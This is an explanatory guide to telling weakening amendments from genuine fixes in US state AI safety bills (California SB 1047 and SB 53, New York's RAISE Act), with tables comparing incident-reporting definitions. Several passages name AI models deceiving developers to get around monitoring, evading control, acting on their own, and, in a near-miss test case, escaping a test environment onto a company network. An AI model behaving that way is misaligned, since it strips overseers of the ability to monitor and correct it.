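# Telling weakening amendments apart from legitimate fixes to AI bills

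## How AI bills are amended, and why one change gets two names

Legislators amend, or change the wording of, most major bills several times between introduction and the final vote, sometimes to correct a mistake and sometimes to win over an opponent. Since 2024 several American states have taken up bills on advanced AI, and much of the argument over them has been about how to describe the amendments. Often an amendment's defenders call it a technical fix while its critics say the same few lines gut the bill.

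California's SB 1047 is a good example of this. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to cover the most advanced AI models, broadly those costing more than $100 million to develop. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, the bill would have required developers to test those models for safety and plan how to turn them off, and would have let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

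Two weeks before that vote, on 15 August, Wiener accepted a package of amendments that, among other changes, altered the legal standard for developers and dropped a planned new regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that some people believed the changes "weaken the legislation". Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) quotes Wiener calling them "very reasonable amendments". The AI company Anthropic (2024), which had asked for many of the changes, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now "substantially improved" and roughly halfway between the original and the version the company wanted.

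These labels do not flatly contradict each other. People who said "weaken" were comparing the new text with the old one, while Anthropic was weighing the bill's benefits against its costs and concluded, with some doubt, that the benefits now outweighed the costs. A bill can improve by requiring less if the dropped requirements did little good. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill before and after the changes, judged them by how much they helped the academics and open-source developers whose complaints he had in mind. He told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" because they did little for those groups. The same writer may also use both labels. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post about an earlier round of changes to the same bill, discusses one of them under the heading "The Big Fix".

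SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, following SB 1047, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

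New York's RAISE Act, by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, began with similar aims but stricter terms. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists a published safety protocol, disclosure of safety incidents within 72 hours, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with language from SB 53. They enacted that rewrite in 2026.

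Colorado's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covered companies that build or use AI for consequential decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. It required them to take reasonable care against discrimination. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it in 2026.

### How a California bill changes

A California bill goes first to policy committees, which deal with its substance. The bill's author can bring changes to the committee ("author's amendments"), or the committee can ask for its own changes before passing the bill ("committee amendments"). This stage leaves the best record, because committee staff write an analysis of each bill that identifies the version and explains what it would do. For example, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzes the text as amended on 8 July and notes at the top that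 further amendments were under consideration. In its analysis of SB 1047, the same committee listed its own proposed changes and said that they would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. That description is also a label, but it comes with a list that readers can check against the text.

The public record is thinner once a bill reaches the appropriations committees, which review bills that would cost the state money. They move the expensive ones to the "suspense file", for which CalMatters (2026) gives thresholds of $50,000 in the Senate and $150,000 in the Assembly. Twice a year, each committee holds one hearing to announce the outcome for every bill in its file, which lawmakers have already decided in private. In May 2026 the two committees killed about a quarter of the bills before them. CalMatters (2025) wrote of an earlier round that, for most such bills, only lobbyists, lawmakers, a few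 staff and the governor's policy team ever learn exactly why. Lorena Gonzalez, who once chaired the Assembly committee, objected to the word "secretive" because anyone can read the committee's fiscal estimates and analyses and weigh in. The estimates are public, as she says, but they don't explain why the committee took out a particular clause.

The SB 1047 amendments came out of this process. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024) is a transcript of the hearing on 15 August, at which the chair, Buffy Wicks, read out decisions on 315 bills. She covered SB 1047 in one sentence, saying it would pass with author's amendments to change reporting and auditing requirements and to narrow the provisions on CalCompute, a public computing cluster. She did not mention the change to the legal standard or the removal of the regulator, which newspapers led with the next day.

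The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File* (2024), the written results for that day, gives even less detail and does not distinguish the author's changes from the committee's. Wicks announced that another AI bill, SB 942, was passing with author's amendments to delay its start and make technical changes, but its written entry reads only "Do pass as amended." The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) gives more detail. Its line on SB 53 records that the committee struck the requirement for third-party audits and raised the threshold for a covered developer from $100 million to $500 million, but gives no reason for either change. The same list has several of Wiener's other bills passing "with author's amendments" but SB 53 passing "as amended", which suggests that these two changes were not his idea. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) still used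 one-line descriptions.

Even the plain label "author's amendments" shows only who proposed the changes. Wiener said openly that his amendments to SB 1047 responded to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry, but the committee's procedure didn't require him to disclose this.

The amendments were also announced before their text was public. Wicks told the hearing, on a Thursday, that the wording of most amendments would be available on Monday. The bill history at FastDemocracy shows that the Assembly amended the bill that Monday, 19 August, and again on the 22nd. Wiener's "very reasonable" and the newspaper's "weaken" therefore both appeared before the public could read the new bill. In the meantime, Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gave a clear and fairly complete list of the changes. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which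 backed the bill, presented many of them as clarifications or simplifications, though he also wrote that one "narrows the scope of liability". Of the three who labelled the changes, only Anthropic waited for the text, giving its view in a letter of 21 August.

Authors get their last chance to rewrite a bill in the final weeks of the session, as it heads to the floor. SB 53 left the suspense file on 29 August 2025, and by 5 September it had acquired dozens more deletions and additions, the San Francisco Public Press found. One narrowed the bill by limiting the duty to report the theft of a model's core code to cases where someone had been hurt or killed, while another broadened it by lowering from 100 to 50 the number of casualties that make an event a catastrophe. The Assembly passed the bill a week later and the Senate the day after that.

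The documents from such a week are the successive versions of the text, the votes and perhaps a hurried analysis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its September analysis of SB 53 that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, since the amendments had gone into print late the week before. A list of supporters and opponents from that week may therefore describe people's views of an earlier version of the bill. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in discussions. When the paper asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer.

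### How a New York bill changes

In New York, a bill can still be changed after the final vote. The governor can sign it, veto it, or sign it on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, changing the first. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, describes the procedure in its guide *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023). The governor, the leaders of both houses, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private. On signing, the governor usually issues a memo that outlines the deal, sometimes without the specifics. The exact wording becomes public only when a legislator introduces the second bill. Most of these bills pass between January and March, and the original text is the law until they do. The agreement is informal, but Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that had been stopped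 or vetoed.

Hochul therefore signed one text of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 while everyone involved expected another to replace it. Legislators introduced the replacement more than two weeks later, in early January. Until then, the public had descriptions to rely on. The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), called the legislation "nation-leading". City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, reported that the governor had essentially rewritten it using the California law as a base, with a handful of changes to strengthen it.

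Chapter amendments are routine, and the name covers repairs, stricter terms and exemptions. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) reports that Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills the legislature passed that year and negotiated changes to another 88. Some of those deals are plainly repairs. The Rockland County Business Journal describes a change to the Trapped at Work Act, whose ambiguous wording would have accidentally restricted voluntary tuition assistance. Now and then a deal makes a bill stricter. City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021) reports one that gave mortgage providers 30 days, instead of 60, to tell borrowers how to seek a loan modification. In the same article, Senator Diane Savino says "Sometimes you got to swallow it" as she recalls a 2015 agreement that exempted New York City's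 cash-strapped public housing authority from a bill on mold.

The governor's leverage comes from the veto, and a veto threat is the hardest step to document. A veto comes with a written message, but legislators told City & State that governors do not always make a threat explicitly, though the risk is always there. MultiState wrote that in the RAISE talks, Hochul "reportedly" threatened either to replace the whole bill with the California law or to veto it, and evidence about private negotiations rarely gets much firmer than that. California has no equivalent of the chapter amendment, so a governor there who wants changes has to get them before the final vote. That may be why the California governor's office was in the SB 53 discussions.

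### Losses, fixes and the two mistakes

The public labels mix several questions together, so narrower terms are helpful. A provision's *protective reach* is the people, conduct and events it covers, when it applies, who can check compliance, and what follows a breach. To illustrate the other terms, suppose a bill requires AI developers to report to the state every unauthorised entry to a building where they keep their models.

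A *loss* is an amendment that removes a case the drafters meant to cover, without fixing a real defect that required the removal. An exemption for buildings that the developer rents is a loss if nobody has shown that reporting from them causes any difficulty, because a thief can steal the same model from a rented data center.

A *fix* corrects a real defect and weakens the bill's protection no more than the correction requires. The invented bill has such a defect, since a courier who wanders into the wrong lobby would trigger a report. An amendment could limit the reporting duty to entries that could have given someone access to a model, whether through a server room or an unlocked office computer. This amendment is a fix even though the bill would cover fewer events, because it would exclude the couriers and still cover thieves.

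A *concession* is a loss that the sponsor accepts in exchange for votes, a signature or the end of opposition. If the sponsor accepts the exemption for rented buildings to win a committee chair's support, the exemption is a concession. It may be a sensible one, because a bill that fails protects nobody, but it is still a loss. A concession and a fix can both improve a bill's chances of passing, so better odds do not show which one a change is. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the August changes to SB 1047 might make it more likely to pass, which could be true of concessions or fixes.

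People can then make two kinds of mistake. One is a *false alarm*, or calling a fix a loss, as when an advocacy group tells its members that the courier amendment guts the bill. The other is a *missed loss*, in which people mistakenly call a loss a fix, as when the sponsor lists the exemption for rented buildings under "technical changes" in a summary and reporters repeat it.

Advocates who mistake a legitimate fix for a weakening amendment waste effort opposing it. They can make only so many calls and ask only so many favors in the last week of a session, and they will have used some of them on couriers. If they block the fix, the result can be worse, because the defective clause stays in the bill. Reinvent Albany points out that a judge may strike down a badly written law as unconstitutional and undo months of work. Defects also reduce support for a bill before it passes. Anthropic told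 Newsom that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its backers had focused too little, until very late, on keeping out burdensome rules. Anthropic was not neutral, since it would have had to follow those rules, but its explanation is plausible.

If an amendment removes a protection and nobody notices, the sponsor has no reason to ask for anything in return, and later legislators have no reason to restore the protection. The procedures in both states make such a loss easy to miss. A single line read out among hundreds, or a signing memo without specifics, gives an outsider little to object to. Reinvent Albany notes that journalists are also less likely to cover complicated changes that the public will struggle to follow.

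## What counts as a loss of protection

Deciding whether an amendment reduces protection or fixes the bill takes time, so most public arguments about amendments use shortcuts. People count the duties, look at who asked for the change, cite the sponsor's approval or the bill's stated purpose, or guess at the total harm. Each shortcut is right often enough that people are tempted to rely on it.

### Quick tests and where they fail

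Whether developers end up with fewer or lighter duties is only a crude test of whether an amendment weakens a bill, as the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 show. Calvin's overview lists a duty that was removed, the requirement for uniform price schedules, which had little to do with catastrophes. It also lists new duties. Developers would have to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, and auditors would face binding rules. Another change widened the bill without adding a duty. The old text excused harms that a model caused with publicly accessible information. The new text excused them only if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information, so it would no longer excuse harms from a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers.

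Removing a restriction can even increase protection. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to remove wording from SB 1047 that a reader could take to forbid outside testing of a model until someone had tested it. Strict rules can also leave more risks uncontrolled. Writing about toxic substances in the Reagan years, Mendeloff argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* that the field probably suffered from both too much control and too little, and that overregulation was one cause of the underregulation.

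Counting the ways amendments narrow a bill can help show when they need a close look. The September 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But the same amendments also required large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

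A change that a regulated company wants does not always weaken the bill, though other people assume it does. Anthropic's July letter asked for both repairs and clear reductions in protection. Besides the catch-22, the company asked that developers publish their safety plans, which the bill then only required them to file with a new state agency. It also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and for far fewer situations in which the state could sue before any harm had occurred.

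Companies sometimes ask for a wider bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained to the committee that SB 53 left out small firms with powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. One of the trade groups, CCIA, repeated the point after Newsom signed the law. The groups may have had tactical reasons for this, since a bill that covers more companies draws more opposition, but granting the request would still have widened the bill. Tests for regulatory capture, meaning an industry's control over its own rules, may help explain why legislators made a change, but they don't show which cases the new wording covers.

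A sponsor's agreement to an amendment, which its defenders often cite, does not show that the amendment is a legitimate fix, because sponsors also agree to concessions. Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that Wiener defended his August amendments by saying he believed they had addressed the industry's "core concerns". That describes whom the changes satisfied, not whether they reduced protection. A sponsor's account of the defect is useful because the sponsor usually knows better than anyone what the bill was for, but a sponsor who needs votes also has a strong reason to call a concession reasonable.

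A bill's stated purpose is too broad to test amendments against, because almost any amendment could be said to serve it. Wiener's statement for SB 53 said the bill would keep California leading on AI innovation as well as on responsible practices, so a lobbyist could defend an exemption for half the industry as a help to innovation.

In *The Mischief Rule*, the legal scholar Samuel Bray (2021) distinguishes a law's purpose from its "mischief", the problem that prompted it. If a legislature did *b* because of *a*, so that *c*, then the mischief is *a* and the purpose is *c*, which is usually more abstract. One of his examples is a Tennessee statute that required railroad engineers to do everything possible to stop the train for an "animal" on the tracks. The word has no obvious limit, but the court decided that the mischief was mainly derailments, so three geese did not count as animals under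 the statute.

The mischief, meaning the problem that prompted the bill, is a better guide to amendments than the purpose, because a reader can tell whether a particular event falls within it. The committee's analysis of SB 53 illustrates the problem by contrasting a search engine, which might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which could guide that person through making a new one. An amendment that excluded the second case would fail to address the mischief, however much it helped innovation.

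The best quick test is whether an amendment raises or lowers expected harm, the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity. This test is very hard to use because in principle it counts everything, including side effects. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how reducing one health risk can increase another, as when fuel economy standards make cars less safe. Anthropic made a similar argument about incident reports, saying that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract the people handling an incident than to help. If that is right, a longer deadline might reduce harm even though the state would learn of the incident later.

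The expected-harm test also mixes up what an amendment does to a bill's protections with whether it helps the bill become law. A concession that saves a bill from a veto lowers expected harm, so anyone using this test would approve of it and might never notice what protection the bill lost.

### A working test

The five questions below combine the useful parts of the quick tests into a sequence. This sequence is the reference's own and has no legal standing.

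1. Which cases leave the protective reach?
2. What defect do the amendment's defenders claim, and is it real?
3. Would a narrower change have cured it?
4. Is there a backstop that still covers the removed cases?
5. Would the old text have survived in court and worked in practice?

Following this order saves work. If the amendment removes no intended case from the bill, it can't be a loss, and the remaining steps are unnecessary. If it does remove intended cases and nobody can name a real defect, only a backstop can make up for their removal.

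Parts of the sequence date back to *Heydon's Case* (1584), the English decision behind the mischief rule. In it, Lord Coke told judges to ask what the law was before an act, what mischief and defect that law had failed to deal with, what remedy Parliament chose, and the true reason for the remedy. Judges use these questions to read finished statutes, but the questions also work for an amendment if one treats it as a small statute and the earlier bill as the law before it.

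The question about cases comes more from the study of regulatory design. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver suggests an experiment in which people apply a rule to hypothetical situations. The share of their answers that match what the rulemaker wanted measures how well the wording fits the policy. He also compares different wordings of the same rule, which is the idea behind looking for a narrower change.

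Diver's main example is a rule that airline pilots must retire at 60. It is clear and cheap to enforce, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones fly. A rule against pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk" seems closer to the aim, but people will keep arguing about what it means. The August amendments to SB 1047 set a clear rule like the age limit. They exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, and they barred any agency from changing the figure. Small developers would know whether the bill covered them, but it would not cover a dangerous modification that cost $9 million.

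Anyone answering the question about cases also has to say which old text they are comparing with the new one. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported in July that the committee had added third-party audits to SB 53, but they were gone by September. The final bill therefore lost its audits only in comparison with the July text. That text is the better baseline for this clause because adding the audits showed that the committee wanted them.

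SB 53's whistleblower protection is a good test of the whole sequence because the September amendments removed contractors from it. The committee named the people this affected: outside auditors and red-teamers, whom developers hire to attack a model and find its weaknesses. An outside tester who reported that a developer had hidden a dangerous result would no longer have the bill's protection against retaliation.

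The committee's analysis gives no reason for this change except a general wish to address opponents' concerns. The most likely defect is one that Anthropic had raised about SB 1047, whose reference to "any contractor or subcontractor" seemed to cover everyone from data labelers to food vendors. Wording that broad would be a real problem. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and applying the same limit to contractors would have excluded food vendors while still protecting red-teamers. SB 1047's August amendments had reduced the burden in another way, by letting contractors use the developer's internal reporting process instead of setting up their own.

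The trade groups did argue that state and federal law already protected whistleblowers, but Anthropic pointed out in its letter that the existing protections in California's Labor Code cover only employees. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto added that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of law, while a developer could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The trade groups also called the whistleblower section confusing and subjective, but those complaints apply equally to employees, whom the bill still protects. On this evidence, removing contractors was a loss of protection.

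An amendment that goes too far can also leave most of the protection in place if another provision covers the same risk. SB 1047 originally said that a court could order a model deleted. Anthropic thought this extreme and proposed "full securing", which meant deleting all but a few copies and keeping those under high security. The August amendments went further than this narrower proposal and, according to Calvin, removed the explicit references to both deletion and full shutdown. But the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred, as Anthropic noted with some concern in its August letter. A judge could presumably have used that power to order a dangerous model secured or shut down, so the loss of protection was probably small.

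### The value of a clause that might fail

A broad clause protects nobody while a court is blocking it. The question about survival therefore calls for a comparison between a clause that covers more and one that is more likely to last:

*protection = probability that the clause takes effect and stands × protection if it does*

Suppose the original clause would provide 100 units of protection but has only a 40% chance of taking effect and staying in force. Its expected protection is 0.40 × 100 = 40 units. A narrowed clause would provide 70 units and has a 90% chance, so its expected protection is 0.90 × 70 = 63 units. The narrowed clause is better, although its text looks weaker. The original is better only if its chance of taking effect and staying in force exceeds 63%.

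This assumes that a court either upholds the clause or throws all of it out, and that the rest of the bill is unaffected. Severability, the doctrine under which a court can strike one part of a law and leave the rest, complicates both assumptions. William Baude's *Severability First Principles* explains that courts presume the rest survives unless a challenger shows that it can't operate as a law, or that the legislature evidently would not have passed it alone. Somewhat more controversially, the presumption also seems to apply within a single provision that is constitutional in some applications but not others.

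The answer changes if a court would trim the original clause in that way. Suppose it would cut the clause back to the same core that the narrowed version contains, and that this core has a 90% chance of standing. The original then has a 40% chance of surviving in full, worth 100, a 50% chance of surviving only as the core, worth 70, and a 10% chance of yielding nothing. Its expected value is 40 + 35 = 75, compared with 63 for the narrowed version, so the sponsor would have done better not to amend it.

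A clause protects people less than the calculation suggests if an injunction blocks it for years. California enacted a law on children's privacy and safety online in 2022, and four years later the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers the state, was still deciding which parts could take effect.

Severability can also fail, and Lea (2017) warns in *Situational Severability* that a single unconstitutional provision can bring down an entire statute. Suppose the rest of the bill is worth 200 and falls whenever the clause does. The original now yields 0.40 × 300 = 120 and the narrowed version 0.90 × 270 = 243, so the original would need an 81% chance of surviving to match it. Courts can also block a clause and only some of the rest. In the children's privacy case, an earlier ruling blocked one duty along with the provisions that made no grammatical sense without it, and in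 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted a later block on the law's valid remainder.

Suppose a third, narrower wording keeps 90 of the original 100 cases and has an 85% chance of being upheld. Its expected coverage is 76.5 cases, 13.5 more than the amendment's 63. The amendment improved on the old text, but it still contains a loss, because a fix gives up no more than is needed to cure the defect. Sometimes a single added sentence can cure it. Baude argues, in a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that courts should enforce clauses in which the legislature says whether the rest of a law should survive if part is struck down. If courts do so, a sponsor can protect the rest of a bill without giving up any cases.

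The probability used to tell fixes from losses should include only what can go wrong because of the text, such as a lawsuit or a duty that nobody can carry out. If it also includes the votes and the governor's signature, every successful concession looks like a fix. The wider calculation is still useful for deciding whether to accept a deal, though it can go badly wrong. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite its August amendments. In his veto message, he complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. None of the changes on Calvin's list addressed those complaints.

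### Guessed numbers and disagreement about risk

All of these figures are guesses. Nobody knows whether a clause has a 40% or a 30% chance in court, and a person who wants a certain conclusion can choose the number that produces it. Even Diver says his own proposed measures would be expensive proxies at best.

To judge the first example, people need to agree only on whether the original clause had a better than 63% chance of standing, which is the break-even point. If lawyers on both sides give estimates between 20% and 50%, they will reach the same verdict on the amendment even though they disagree considerably about the law. If their estimates run from 50% to 75%, the arithmetic doesn't settle the question, and the amendment should be labeled "unclear". SB 1047's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning is probably also unclear, since the answer depends on how many dangerous modifications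 would cost less than that and how much trouble a vaguer threshold would have caused.

An amendment that removes cases the drafters meant to cover, without improving the clause's chances in court, makes the clause worse whatever those chances are. The removal of SB 53's audits looks like an example. Anthropic had worried that SB 1047's auditors would have to measure compliance with vague language about "reasonable care". That worry had much less force against SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told Bloomberg Law that developers would define their own safety protocols, publish them and then have to follow them, which gives an auditor a written document to check. The committee reported the removal in its September analysis without naming a defect, and noted that the audits had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Cost might be a defect, but someone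 would have to show that. By contrast, removing the catch-22 in SB 1047 was a fix whatever the odds in court, because it made testing easier and gave up nothing the drafters wanted.

Disagreement about AI risk is a harder problem. Bray accepts that two people can see the mischief behind the same law differently. According to the committee's analysis, experts disagree considerably about the danger from rogue or deceptive AI, partly because the evidence is growing but still limited. Someone who thinks that danger is imaginary will see no value in a clause about it.

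SB 53 defines catastrophic risk through three kinds of event: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Someone skeptical of the last risk can still see what that clause covers. If an amendment deleted the clause without fixing a defect, the skeptic and a believer could agree that the bill had lost cases its drafters meant to cover, though the skeptic might welcome the loss.

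People may disagree about whether protection was lost when an amendment, or a package of them, trades one kind of case for another. SB 53's late changes did this by lowering the casualty threshold while narrowing the duty to report a stolen model. Someone who mostly fears mid-sized disasters is better off, but someone who mostly fears that a thief will misuse a stolen model months later is worse off, because the state may not hear of the theft until someone is hurt. No formula will reconcile these two views, so the threshold and the reporting duty need separate labels.

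SB 53's exclusion of contract red-teamers can be judged without predicting what a court would do or deciding how dangerous AI is. Nobody had identified a legal problem that the exclusion would fix, and the bill still protects employees who do the same work.

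## Comparing the old and new text with test cases

To find out which cases an amendment removes, someone has to read the old and new texts closely. This takes a few hours and little legal training, and it has four steps:

1. Collect every dated version of the bill.
2. Compare the definitions before the duties.
3. List every change to the events that trigger a duty, the people who owe it, their deadline and the exemptions.
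4. Run the same test cases through both texts.

A *test case* is a real or imagined event, such as the theft of a model, that a reader checks against the old and new wording to see whether each covers it. The incident-reporting rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are good practice because, in both bills, a few words in a definition changed what developers must report more than pages of other edits did.

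### Collecting the versions

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists the introduced text of SB 1047, ten amended versions from between March and August 2024, and the final text. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists Assembly versions of SB 53 dated 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September 2025.

Skipping a version of a bill can make unrelated changes look like a trade. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the 8 July text and then prints the changes Wiener had agreed to make, including a lower casualty threshold for a catastrophe. Those changes went into the 17 July version, so the lower threshold was not won in September in exchange for weaker reporting rules. A reader who compares 8 July directly with 5 September will see both changes together and may take them for a trade.

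The 2 September version is similarly useful because it followed the Appropriations Committee's decision of 29 August. A phrase that first appears in the 5 September version therefore probably came from later negotiations.

Legislative staff sometimes write a new analysis after a bill is amended. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing on 11 September, Bauer-Kahan explains that SB 53 had returned to her committee because it had been substantially amended on the Assembly floor since July. Her staff wrote a second analysis for that hearing, which readers can compare with the first.

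Summaries by outsiders are less reliable, even when experts write them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of reportable incident, but the law has four. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that losing control of a model counts if it causes injury or "major property damage", and that the law protects contractors who blow the whistle. Both claims are close to the July bill, but neither is true of the enacted law.

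### Definitions before duties

A duty covers only what its defined terms cover. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The term "critical safety incident" appears in the duty to report within 15 days, a faster duty for emergencies, the list of topics a safety plan must address and the rules for the state's annual summary. It also helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection. Changing the definition changes all of these provisions, even if their wording stays the same.

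Comparing only the July and enacted versions of the emergency duty, for example, would miss a change in what it covers. The committee added the duty in July. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The enacted law keeps this rule nearly intact. But since September, the theft of a model has counted as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or bodily injury. If a developer learns that a thief is about to use a stolen model to make a weapon, the 24-hour duty doesn't apply until someone is hurt or killed.

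Definitions can also depend on other definitions. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk. That line stayed the same from July to September, but the definition of "catastrophic risk" changed. In July it covered disasters in which a model carried out or assisted in a cyberattack. By September it covered a cyberattack only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to help it shut down hospital computers, and 60 patients die. This would have been a reportable incident under the July text, but apparently is not under the enacted law. The old wording did have a problem, since ordinary software can also "assist in a cyberattack", as the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told the committee.

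The verbs need checking after the definitions. The July bill said that a large developer "shall" report incidents involving any of its foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size. The enacted law keeps "shall" only for frontier models and says that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving smaller ones. If someone steals a large developer's second-best model, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, the enacted law makes reporting the theft optional, even if people die as a result.

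Counting the verbs can miss a weakened provision, though. In the July bill the attorney general "may" adopt regulations that change which developers the law covers, while in the enacted law the Department of Technology "shall" recommend changes every year. The provision became weaker despite the stronger verb, because the attorney general could have changed the law's coverage and the department can only advise the legislature to do it.

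### SB 53's incidents in July and September

The table compares the July definition, including the committee's amendments, with the 5 September text, which became law. Model weights are the files that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Event | July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies out the weights without permission | Always an incident | Only if death or bodily injury results |
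| Harm results from a catastrophic risk | An incident | An incident, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | If this causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | If this causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | Always an incident | Only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
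| A model first reaches a danger threshold from the developer's own safety plan | Always an incident | Not an incident |

The change to the theft provision consists of seven words, "that results in death or bodily injury". The committee's September analysis mentions it in one of 13 bullet points, which refers to "certain categories" of incident without naming them, so readers have to check the definition to learn that model theft is one of them.

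According to the San Francisco Public Press, the amendments turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". That description is accurate for the rule on stolen weights but too strong for the law as a whole. A developer must still report a model that deceives it in a sufficiently dangerous way, even if nobody has been harmed. The rule on losing control of a model was never an early warning, because the July text already required some harm before a developer had to report.

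Other changes strengthened some parts of the reporting rules and weakened others. The July amendments had limited the duty to report to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, but the September text extended it to every frontier developer, so a startup that trains a frontier model now has to report its incidents. However, the committee's account of the penalties includes fines only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the startup seems to face no fine if it fails to report. The basic deadline stayed at 15 days, and developers gained an explicit right to amend a report when they learn more. New exemptions excluded risks that come from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, or from lawful activity by the federal government.

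### The same change in New York

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025. It gave large developers 72 hours to disclose a "safety incident", counted from when they learned of it or had good reason to believe it had happened. The term covered known cases of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from certain causes. It also covered four kinds of warning sign:

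- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft or escape of the weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model

A warning sign counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", though nobody had to be hurt first. This made reporting conditional, although The Public Press reports that State Senator Gounardes wrote the bill to require "unconditional" advance reporting. The condition would have excluded, for example, an employee opening the wrong folder of weights, but still covered a theft by a foreign intelligence service.

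The 2026 rewrite replaced "safety incident" with "critical safety incident" and adopted California's injury requirement. The Public Press examined the rewrite before the final vote and found that these changes took 12 lines of California's text in a 455-line amendment. The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline and presented it as a win because California allows 15 days.

A short reporting deadline gives little warning if it starts running late. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March, someone uses them to injure people on 1 September, and the developer learns of each event on the day it happens. SB 53's July text, with its 15-day deadline, would have required a report by 16 March, but the rewritten RAISE Act, with its 72-hour deadline, does not require one until 4 September.

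### Three test cases

The results for all four texts are below. "Probably" means that the answer depends on a phrase that a court would have to interpret.

| Test case | SB 53, July | SB 53, enacted | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury yet | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Near miss in internal testing | Only with deception or a new danger threshold | Only with dangerous deception | Probably, if serious | Probably not |
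| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably | No | Probably, if the model had a link to New York | No |

The two texts differ most clearly on **stolen weights**. The July bill covered any unauthorized copying, while the enacted law covers it only after an injury. A thief can alter stolen weights to remove a model's safeguards, so a warning is most useful before anyone uses them. Even after an injury, the developer has to report only if it learns that the injury came from the stolen copy, which may be running in another country.

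One test case is a near miss. Suppose that during an internal test, a model gets out of its test environment and reaches other parts of the company's network. Staff notice within an hour and shut it down before it does any damage. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company.

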